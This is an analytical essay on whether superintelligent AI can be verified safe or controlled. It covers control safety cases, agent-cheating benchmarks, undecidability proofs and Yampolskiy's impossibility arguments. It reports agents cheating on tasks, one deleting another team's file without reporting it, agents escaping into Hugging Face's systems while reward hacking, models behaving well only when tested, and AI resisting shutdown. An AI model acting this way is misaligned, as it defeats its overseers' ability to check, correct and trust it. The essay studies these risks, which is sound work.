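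AI developers can argue that a model is too weak to cause a certain harm, that their safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. The first argument is the easiest to test, and companies have relied on it heavily, but it cannot be made for a superintelligence.

Tomek Korbak and colleagues worked through an argument from safeguards in *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025). In their example, a company uses an AI agent internally and wants to show that the agent won't leak sensitive data. Testers make models that try to leak data in a copy of the workplace, and the company measures how often the models succeed. The argument depends on three claims: that the testers brought out the model's full ability to leak, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and that the company allows a cautious margin when it predicts the real risk.

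This method deals with part of the common-cause problem because it tests all the safeguards together against an opponent trying to defeat them, so nobody has to multiply separate failure rates. But the testers have to bring out the worst the model can do, and they could hardly be sure of doing that with a system much smarter than they are.

Safety cases have also entered company policy. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind committed to reviewing a safety case before externally releasing any model that reached certain levels of dangerous capability.

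Outside checks are beginning as well. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story from December 2026, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to set up an internal safety team and bring in an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. By the same date they are to announce how they will introduce internal controls meant to ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

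These dates add specifics to an accord that the companies signed with the White House in September. The pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies may also hire their auditors a month before any minimum standards exist, and the standards will be the companies' own. None of the dated commitments requires a safety case, although one would give an auditor specific claims to check. The usefulness of the audits also depends heavily on how much the auditors may see and publish, as METR found when Anthropic redacted its most informative evidence.

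### Measured failure rates

Some of the evidence for safety cases comes from tests of how often AI agents misbehave. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

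The test has 25 scenarios set in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case where an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Low rates add up over many runs. At 0.8% per run, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs, and at 4.1% the chance is 98%. But these rates are averages over 25 scenarios, and the rates in individual scenarios can differ widely. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%. Whether its users saw it cheat would then depend on how often their work resembled that scenario.

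Other tests have produced quite different rates. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gave models hacking exercises with set limits and counted any step outside them as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. These models are older than the leading ones in Gray Swan's test, and the tasks were different, so the figures don't show that models have improved.

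Even tests of the same skill can give different results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites one earlier audit that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a popular cybersecurity test, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis examined each of 1,518 attempts by 22 models and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful ones in the standard condition. Explicit warnings reduced the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but a stricter prompt increased it for four models. A measured failure rate therefore depends on the model, the task, the instructions and how closely the auditors look.

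These rates are a poor guide to how often a more capable model with different training would cheat. AISI concluded that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Researchers therefore cannot simply extend a trend from weaker models to stronger ones.

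A stronger system may also behave well only during tests, or cheat in ways that graders don't notice. Its measured rate of cheating could then fall while its real rate rose. Asking the model about its behavior is a poor remedy. When AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules.

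Most of these scenarios also involve only minor harm, and nobody knows how the rate of minor cheating relates to the chance of a catastrophe. There is some reason to think they are connected. InternetUA links the July escape of OpenAI's agents to reward hacking. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test.

### Estimating risk without a record

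The main criticism of applying safety engineering to superintelligence is that failure probabilities come from experience, and nobody has experience of superintelligence. Turchin observed that nuclear and air safety depend on knowledge gained from many small accidents. People can't learn about superintelligence this way if the first accident may be too catastrophic to recover from.

To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, engineers need about three million uses without a failure. The space shuttle flew successfully 24 times before the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, a record compatible with a failure rate as high as 12% at the same confidence level. These figures assume that future uses will be like earlier ones, which is doubtful for a system that learns.

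Barrett and Baum replied that the risk is less novel than it appears, because it still involves people, the technology they build, and chains of events that lead to harm, all of which established methods can analyze. Even without numbers, a fault tree can show what might go wrong, which early signs to watch for and where a precaution would help. They also thought researchers should eventually estimate the probabilities, carefully, because the stakes are so high.

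Engineers can also estimate the chance of events too rare to count. They calculate the risk of a reactor meltdown largely from the records of pumps, valves and generators, which fail often enough to measure. Some of the equipment around an AI, such as power switches and network hardware, has similar records, but the AI itself has none, and it may influence when and how the other parts have to work. A switch that has worked in 10,000 routine tests may never have been tested against a system that was trying to keep people from reaching it.

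Another answer is to build a record of incidents from weaker systems. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the White House task force that oversees the accord told AI companies in October 2026 to report incidents. Reports about near misses could reveal shared causes of failure long before anyone builds a superintelligence. They will help predict its behavior only to the extent that it fails in the same ways as its predecessors.

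The engineers' reply is convincing for choosing between designs. Giving each of three layers its own power supply makes a joint failure less likely whatever the true failure rates are, so engineers can choose that design without a record of superintelligence. The reply is much less convincing for deciding whether to switch a superintelligence on. To decide that, people need to know whether the remaining risk is closer to one in a million or one in ten, and they can't yet determine this with the methods of safety engineering.

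## The argument that harm cannot be decided in advance

If people could prove that a system will never do harm, they could switch it on without needing a record of past failures. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no general method can provide such proofs. The argument rests on the halting problem, a 1930s result about the limits of computation.

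### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A program that starts at 10 and subtracts 1 until it reaches 0 stops after ten steps. If it adds 1 each time instead, it never reaches 0 and never stops, given unlimited memory. These two are easy to tell apart, but it can be very hard to tell whether a longer program will stop. Running it gives an answer only if it stops. If it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or never.

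The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm, or fixed step-by-step procedure, can do this correctly in every case. Suppose somebody had written such an algorithm, called Halt. A programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program as its input and works like this:

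1. It asks Halt whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If Halt answers yes, Contrary runs forever.
3. If Halt answers no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text as input, it runs forever if Halt outputs that Contrary will stop, and it stops if Halt outputs that Contrary will run forever. Halt is wrong either way, so no such algorithm can exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares Halt to a library catalog that states whether each book will have a sequel. The catalog fails if an author looks up their own book and does the opposite.

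A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input. Many of its cases may still be easy, as the two counting programs show.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues showed that anyone who could always predict harm could also solve the halting problem. They used a reduction, which turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that solving the second solves the first.

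In this argument, R is a program and D is its input, which for a superintelligence could be the state of the world. The function Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise, and it must find the answer without harming anyone itself. A second function, Control(R, D), calls Harm(R, D), blocks the program if the result is TRUE, and lets it run if the result is FALSE.

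The proof needs one more program, HaltHarm(T, I), which has two lines. The first runs some program T on some input I. The second runs HarmHumans(), an operation that harms people and takes a finite time. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and is always right.
2. Pick any program T and input I.
3. Ask Harm about the program HaltHarm with the input (T, I).
4. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to its second line and harms people. If T never stops, HaltHarm never gets there and nobody comes to harm.
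5. Harm therefore returns TRUE exactly when T stops.
6. Harm would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Nobody has to run HaltHarm, because Harm is supposed to classify a program before it runs. Step 4 requires that T can't hurt anyone by itself, and Alfonseca and colleagues ensure this by treating T as an abstract machine cut off from the world.

The proof is correct, but it has little to do with harm or intelligence. If the second line played a song instead, the same steps would show that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever play a song, even though people can still predict what a music player will do.

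To apply the theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that it could simulate any other program, that its input could contain any program, and that it had some operation that harms humans. They concluded that containment is "incomputable", meaning that no algorithm can do the job of Control in every case.

This step is weaker than the proof. A machine that can simulate any program doesn't have to run every program in its input. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and eraser is in effect a universal machine, but that doesn't mean nobody can predict whether an accountant will turn violent after finishing a sum. The result would apply to a particular AI if it ran every computation it received and did harm when the computation finished, but its builders would have no reason to design it that way.

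*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* concludes more broadly from Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. A similar objection seems to apply, since an ordinary laptop with enough memory can run any program, yet much of what it runs is predictable.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice proved a much more general result about properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, no algorithm can tell for every password checker whether it accepts exactly one password. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, for any property that some machines have and others lack. Whether a program has fewer than 1,000 lines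 is such a property, but anyone can decide it by counting.

They infer from Rice's theorem that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, since displaying superintelligence is also a property that some programs have and others lack. But people usually judge intelligence by setting tasks and looking at the results rather than by reading code, and a machine that kept solving problems no person could solve would give strong evidence of its ability. Rice's theorem also doesn't directly cover a definition of intelligence that includes speed, because it concerns what a program computes, and a program that finds the best chess move in a second computes the same thing as one that takes a billion years. People could still fail to recognize a superintelligence that hid its abilities, but that danger doesn't depend on the theorem.

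### Prediction and isolation

Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every combination of program and input, whether harm will result. For any single combination, the answer is yes or no, and a one-line program can print the correct one. The difficulty is finding out which answer is correct, and undecidability does not make that impossible in any particular case. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) compares this to mathematics, where no algorithm can tell which statements have proofs, but mathematicians still prove theorems.

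One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples has since shown that particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be settled. A busy beaver is a very simple kind of program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before stopping, and no algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 the record holder among programs with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had managed to analyze about 40 others, so one of them might still have beaten it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof and confirmed the record. The general problem remains undecidable, and programs with six states are far harder to analyze.

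The theorem also concerns prediction, so it does not rule out physical isolation. A locked room with no network connection holds a harmful program and a harmless one equally well, and nobody has to know which is inside. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that people can contain a superintelligence perfectly, then ask whether experts could verify that it is safe to release. Although the paper's title suggests that containment itself must fail, the theorem applies to the decision to release the system.

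The paper's title depends on an unusual definition of containment. A machine counts as containable only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act when there isn't. Blocking every program fails this test because it blocks harmless ones too. People who mainly want to avoid catastrophe would accept a less exact strategy.

A guard can also stop HaltHarm without predicting its behavior. If HarmHumans() is a recognizable instruction, the guard can let the program run and intercept that instruction. This works for a clearly defined act, such as opening a network connection, but people may recognize many other harms only after they have happened.

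### A checker that may refuse

Developers also choose which program to run. An engineer can design a bridge that will stand up without being able to tell whether every possible arrangement of steel would. This reply is weaker when an AI writes programs and submits them to people, because the AI then chooses which programs they see. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines that situation. A gatekeeper has to judge each program from its code, and one of the rules is that a program must never open a certain safe.

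The gatekeeper can approve programs it can prove harmless and refuse all others. Suppose programs take no input and can do harm only through the instruction "open the safe". A simple checker could approve any program that lacks this instruction. If a program contains it, the checker approves only if every loop has a fixed limit and a complete trial run, with the safe disconnected, never reaches the instruction. Consider two programs:

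- Program A goes through the even numbers from 4 to 100 and checks that each is the sum of two prime numbers. If it finds one that isn't, it opens the safe.
- Program B does the same but has no upper limit.

Program A has 49 numbers to check. The trial run finds that 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and so on up to 100 = 3 + 97. It never reaches the instruction, so the checker approves the program.

In Pérez-Acle's example, Program B opens the safe only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture was still unproved when he wrote in November 2026. The checker refuses Program B because the program has no limit. If the conjecture is true, the checker has refused a harmless program.

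This is compatible with the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues because the checker does not have to classify every program correctly. It always finishes and never approves a harmful program, but it rejects some harmless ones. A better checker would reject fewer of them. For instance, it could accept a proof submitted with the code, and Program B would then pass if somebody proved the conjecture.

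A checker that never approves a harmful program can't be improved to the point where it approves every harmless one. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for evidence that would make the checker approve it and opens the safe if it finds any. If the checker approved this program, the safe would open, so the checker can't approve it. The program therefore never finds such evidence and is harmless. Every such checker must refuse a harmless program of this kind, which is about as long as the checker itself.

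How much this matters depends on who writes the programs. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs showed that hard cases are rare unless someone constructs them on purpose. An AI trying to get harmful code past the checker might well construct them, but the checker would refuse any program it could not prove harmless. It would also refuse some useful programs, though developers can reduce that number by rewriting them until it can prove them harmless.

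Pérez-Acle also considers a confidentiality rule that is harder to check than "never open the safe". A program's published report must be the same whichever of two secret memos the program received. This is close to Lampson's confinement problem. Two reports that have matched so far may differ in the next line, and a line missing from one report may still appear later. No algorithm can therefore confirm every leak or clear every program that doesn't leak. A cautious checker could still approve programs that never read the memo.

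### Systems that always stop

Melo and colleagues would avoid the halting problem by building AI that always stops. A neural network that computes a single output does so in a fixed number of steps. In principle, people could try every possible input and have a "judge function" mark each output as acceptable or not, so whether the network always behaves acceptably is decidable. But an input of just 125 characters can take about 10³⁰¹ values, so nobody could finish the test.

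They therefore suggest judging each output as the system produces it. If the judge rejects an output, a filter replaces it with a default that the judge accepts. Every output that leaves the system meets the judge's standard, however the network behaves inside. This makes the system slower, and less useful whenever the default replaces a good answer.

An AI agent complicates this because it runs a model repeatedly, using the result of each step to choose the next, and this loop might never end even if every step does. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest a penalty for running time that eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter seems more dependable, because the penalty works only if the system pursues the goal its builders wrote down, and Melo and colleagues warn that a trained system might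 not.

A system that always stops can still do harm. For example, it might print a recipe for poison and then stop. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of stopping makes alignment decidable, but does not make the system aligned or the check computationally practical. Their filter is also only as good as its judge, and they consider defining that judge the main difficulty.

Pérez-Acle calculated how long an exact check can take. If a program may run for at most T steps, a checker can run it in isolation for T steps to find out whether it opens the safe. Reading the code instead can't always give the answer much sooner, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, much like Contrary. A checker that answers before time runs out is wrong about that program, so one that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running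 the program itself.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle every question about them is decidable. A program that goes through all its possible states without opening the safe must then repeat one, and from then on it can do nothing new. But a program with only 300 bits of memory, enough for fewer than 40 characters of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

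These are worst cases. For ordinary programs, a checker can often find a shortcut if it is allowed to decline to answer when it finds none. If the forbidden act is recognizable, people can also run the program in a sandbox that blocks the act. In the worst case, this takes about as much computing as the always-correct check.

### Are restricted programs useful enough?

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection that developers could restrict themselves to programs they can verify. They answered that this approach "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence". In their view, a machine that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a programming language able to express any computation, powerful sensors, and the state of the world as its input.

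The programming language is not much of an obstacle to proof. Experts proved seL4, the core of an operating system, correct even though it is written in C, which can express any computation in the relevant sense. A limit on running time also rules out little. If a program for designing vaccines must stop within a year, people lose only the answers that would have taken longer.

Their point about the state of the world is stronger. A system that responds to whatever people tell it may encounter situations its verifiers never described. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a related argument about systems that modify themselves. It applies Rice's theorem to whether such a system stays safe, and concludes that only a "Narrow AI", one whose behavior has stopped evolving, can be certified to stay safe automatically. It also argues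 that every containment strategy gives up generality, speed of verification or exactness. Developers could instead freeze each version of a system and check it before use, but they would have to repeat the work for every version.

People can also check what an unrestricted AI produces without verifying the AI itself. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. People can trust the 13-million-line proof without establishing anything about Claude's intentions. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof.

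This answer works well for mathematics, where success can be defined exactly, but poorly for Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples, because no checker can certify that a plan to end poverty will work. They have shown that restrictions make a system less useful, and for open-ended problems the loss may be large. Their claim that no restricted system could be useful is a prediction about engineering and does not follow from the theorem.

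### A small error rate

Alfonseca and colleagues conceded that people handle other undecidable problems with approximate methods. They wrote that such methods would at best leave an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) first posted the proof as a preprint, in which the corollary about containment appeared without this concession.

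The concession is too pessimistic in one respect. A checker can err by approving a harmful program or by refusing a harmless one, and the cautious checker described above errs only by refusing harmless programs. It never approves a harmful one, provided that its rules are sound and describe harm correctly.

It is also too optimistic because an error rate is an average over some collection of programs, and a checker with a very low average can still fail badly on particular ones. Letting the checker make random choices would not help. If such a checker were right at least two times in three on every program, an ordinary algorithm could work through the possible sequences of random choices and take the most common answer. That answer would always be right, so the algorithm would do what the theorem rules out, as Pérez-Acle notes. Any checker that always answers, whether or not it uses random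 choices, must therefore be wrong more than a third of the time on some programs.

A low average is useful when nobody is looking for those programs. A superintelligence that could study the checker might look for them, just as it might look for an input that passes every layer of a defense.

Alfonseca and colleagues also observe that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that a phone app won't start a nuclear war. Computability theory rules out a universal method for guaranteeing that the risk is zero, but they don't claim it can be used to determine whether the same confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence. Engineers have no guarantee of zero risk for aircraft either, so the size of the remaining risk matters more than whether it is exactly zero.

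### Proofs about real software

In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software does what it should, was available only for highly restricted programs and inputs. One reason was the labor it required. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the seL4 project took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code.

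AI has made this work much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

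The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude proved that for every input below a size limit, the program would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limit as 64 megabytes and reports that the work took a few weeks. The proof covers every input below that limit, whereas testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

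The project also shows how developers deal with undecidability in practice. Claude patched bugs it found along the way, so some proofs are about corrected programs. It found no proof for some targets, and Anthropic said it would publish the specifications for those. A missing proof doesn't show that a program has a bug, just as the refusal of Program B doesn't show that Goldbach's conjecture is false.

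The guarantees cover only 239 particular ways of calling the libraries, in programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They do not rule out other kinds of bug. More generally, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs.

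### Why harm is harder to specify

A proof about a program needs a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do or avoid. For memory safety, the specification can require that the program never read or write outside its allocated memory. For a pair of programs that compress and restore files, it can require that restoring a compressed file return the original. The programming blog kirancodes.me quotes a theorem of this second kind that covers all data of less than one gigabyte. Both specifications refer only to data inside a computer.

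Nobody has written a comparable specification of harm. It would have to describe people, what is good or bad for them, and how a program's output affects them. When a system recommends a dose of medicine, whether the dose does harm depends on the patient's weight and other drugs, whether the nurse reads it correctly, and what would have happened without treatment. Even if a specification could include all of that, people would still disagree about whether a medicine that extends a life but makes it more painful does harm.

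Alfonseca and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming that harm is an explicit operation, HarmHumans(). Their theorem shows that harm would be undecidable in general even if people had a perfect definition of it. In practice, the lack of a definition is the more immediate obstacle, because without one nobody can start proving that a particular system is harmless.

As proofs become faster to write, the difficulty of specifying harm becomes more obvious. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post for a company that verifies software, argues that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to specifying and modeling the system. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid for a given specification, but not that the specification describes what people wanted. If a specification of harm left out psychological harm, a system could be proved to meet it and still drive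 people to despair.

Learned systems add a further difficulty, because nobody knows how to derive a general statement about what a language model will write from the numbers it learned in training. Somebody might prove that the code programmers wrote to run the model never crashes, but that proof would hold whether the model wrote a recipe for soup or a recipe for poison. A proof of memory safety can likewise be useful evidence in a safety case, but only for the claim that the software has no memory errors.

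Formal verification may be more useful for the container than for the AI inside it. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* uses the example of the sandbox from the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. A sandbox is ordinary software, and its specification can list what the program inside may read, write and connect to without mentioning harm. If a flaw in the sandbox violates the specification, no valid proof will exist, and the failed attempt to find one may lead developers to the flaw. Like Lampson's rules, though, such a proof covers only the channels included in the specification, and it can't stop the system from influencing the people who read its output.

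## The argument that superintelligence cannot be controlled at all

The undecidability theorem leaves open whether people could control a particular superintelligence well enough for practical purposes. Yampolskiy (2020) went further in *On Controllability of AI*, concluding that researchers will never find a design for a controlled superintelligence because none exists. A journal version followed as *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022). The title of his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, includes the conclusion and two of the supporting claims.

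Yampolskiy defines the problem as how people can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence greater than their own. He concentrates on the hardest version, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that easier versions have solutions. For example, he calls a tic-tac-toe program that never changes "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe".

### Four kinds of control

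Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | What the passenger gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | Protection from a badly worded or badly timed order |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | The choice of exactly when and where to stop |
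| Aligned | Drives to the next rest stop, because it infers that the passenger wants a restroom | The right to have the order taken at face value |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it thinks the passenger would benefit from a workout | The decision itself |

A car under explicit control can kill its passenger by following the passenger's orders, while one under delegated control may keep the passenger safe and fit but no longer lets them decide where to go. Yampolskiy treats the two kinds of control in between as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. He also considers merging people with machines, but expects the human brain to become a bottleneck that the combined system eventually stops using.

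Yampolskiy's main example of delegated control is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy calls present humanity H₀ and the extrapolated version H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀. An AI that served the extrapolated version would answer to people who don't exist and whose values we might reject. They might even conclude that humanity should die out.

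He also argues, mistakenly, that an ideal advisor must have different values from ours because one with the same values would not be very useful. An advisor can share our values and still know things we don't, just as a navigator who wants to reach the same harbor as the captain is useful because she knows the coast. The concern about extrapolated values is better founded, since people might not recognize a mistaken result.

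The trade-off is also less severe if people can take a decision back. A passenger who lets the car choose the route but can stop it at any time has delegated the driving and is still in control in the ordinary sense. Delegating to a superintelligence would likewise leave people in control if they could still overrule it. Yampolskiy doubts that they could, because most goals give an AI a reason to resist being switched off. He notes that researchers have proposed fixes, but that some of these make unrealistic assumptions about how the person at the switch behaves. This is a serious objection to delegation, but it depends on the AI's goals and does not follow from the definitions of the four kinds of control.

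### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy's proof that explicit control is impossible uses a single order, "Disobey!" The AI can obey this order only by disobeying it, so whatever it does, it fails to do as it was told, and he counts that as being out of control. He modeled the order on the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", and on the self-referring sentence in Gödel's proof of incompleteness. The order differs from one to draw a four-sided triangle, which fails only because nobody can draw one.

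If the order refers to itself, the logic is sound, and no agent can obey every order that can be put into words. But this is as true of a soldier as of a superintelligence, and a sergeant does not lose control of the army by ordering a recruit to disobey that very order. An AI could reply that the order makes no sense and wait for another one. Designers can also prevent such orders by limiting the available commands, as in an elevator, where the buttons let passengers choose a floor but none refers to whether the elevator obeys.

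The paradox therefore rules out perfect obedience to an unlimited range of orders, but people can be safe without that. The real danger of explicit control comes from consistent orders, such as one that makes a car stop in the middle of the highway.

### Unpredictable, unexplainable, unverifiable

In *Future with AI* (2023), a set of slides for Kentucky lawmakers, Yampolskiy listed predictability, explainability and verifiability among the tools people would need to control an AI. He argues that none of them is fully available for a superintelligence.

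He offers an explicit proof for unpredictability. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines it as the inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions an intelligent system will take, even when people know its goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
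3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

The proof applies only to a person working alone. Developers who run a copy of the system on the same input may learn what it will do even if they can't work out the decision themselves. The proof also concerns only predicting every decision, and Yampolskiy states that it doesn't rule out predicting decisions better than chance.

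People often need to predict much less than that. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would choose, but they could predict that it would try to win. They could also make sure that it played only legal moves, by having it choose from a list of them. The proof does not rule out the same kind of guarantee about a superintelligence. Such a guarantee is difficult because "harmless action" lacks the exact definition that "legal move" has.

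Yampolskiy also cites people who disagree that a world with superintelligence would be unknowable. Bostrom thought that economics could partly predict how competing agents would behave, and that the values people gave a superintelligence would indicate what sort of world it would create. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics would still let people exclude some possibilities. Both men were describing broad outcomes, so they can be right even if the proof is correct. Whether a broad prediction is good enough depends on the outcome, since an accurate forecast that an AI will achieve its goal is not reassuring if the goal is bad.

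Yampolskiy defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. The case for it combines a theorem with a counting argument. The theorem, by Arthur Charlesworth, limits how far an agent can satisfy a strict, deductive test of understanding itself. Yampolskiy infers that a system that can't understand itself can't explain itself. But an agent that fails this test may still give a useful partial account of itself, and people or other programs may be able to explain parts of it that it can't.

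The counting argument starts from the fact that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and some possible minds have more. If a machine has eleven states and its observer has only ten, at least two of the machine's states must look the same to the observer. This is correct, but people understand many things that have far more states than they could keep track of. For example, a cook can explain why water boils without tracking its individual molecules.

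The argument rules out only a complete explanation. To control an AI adequately, people might need to know only whether it is deceiving them, and a simplified explanation could be enough for that. But a simplified explanation might leave out the part that matters, especially if the AI itself supplies it. Neither the theorem nor the counting argument shows how large that risk is.

Yampolskiy argues for unverifiability mostly with quotations, along with the undecidability results. Several of the writers he quotes say that a proof of safety can contain an error or rest on a false assumption about the physical world. One of them, Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, warned that nobody should take "provable safety" to mean a 100% guarantee. Others point out that tests can't show that a system has no bugs.

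These statements are true of all software. They rule out certainty, but an engineer who accepts that a proof might be wrong can still use it to reduce the risk. The computer scientist Gerwin Klein makes a stronger claim, that nobody can verify the safety of a system capable of truly unexpected behavior. Chess computers are a counterexample in a narrow domain, since their moves can surprise everyone and still be legal. Klein's claim is harder to answer for a system that acts in the whole world.

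### Theorems from other fields

Yampolskiy supports these claims with impossibility results from more than a dozen fields, including economics, physics and moral philosophy. He argues that solving the control problem would require solving problems known to be unsolvable.

The good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby comes from control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other changing systems. It states that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't regulate a superintelligence, because they can't model one.

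But the theorem is about the best possible regulator, and much simpler ones are often good enough. Ashby also discussed regulators that respond only to errors, as an ordinary thermostat does. Such a device can never be perfect, because it turns on the heat only after the temperature has drifted from its target. A thermostat still keeps a house comfortable, because a room one degree too cold does no lasting harm. Yampolskiy would reply that an error by a superintelligence might be impossible to correct. That may be so, but his conclusion then depends on a claim about the size of the first error, which the theorem does not address.

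The results about values also rule out only a perfect solution. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system for ranking three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions, and other theorems show that no statistical prediction can meet several common standards of fairness at once, except in unusual cases. An AI therefore can't satisfy every reasonable standard for combining people's preferences. Governments can't either, but some still do much better than others, and the same could be true of AIs.

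Yampolskiy presents much of this material as direct quotations, and acknowledges that he was "forced to cherry-pick quotes" because he could not reproduce whole papers. He also left much of the work of applying the results unfinished. *Limits to the Controllability of AGI* (von Wendt and Ellen), a summary of the paper, includes a call for collaborators in which he asked other researchers to work out how dozens of results bear on AI safety, because he did not have time to address most of them. Until someone does this work, the long list of theorems is weaker evidence that superintelligence cannot be controlled than it appears to be.

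### From imperfect to inadequate

The proofs above are about perfect obedience, complete prediction and full explanation. To conclude from them that control will fail, Yampolskiy also needs to show that imperfect control is not enough. He says that where human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

One reason he gives is that every security system eventually fails. He writes, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." This is correct if the risk stays constant, since even small risks accumulate over time.

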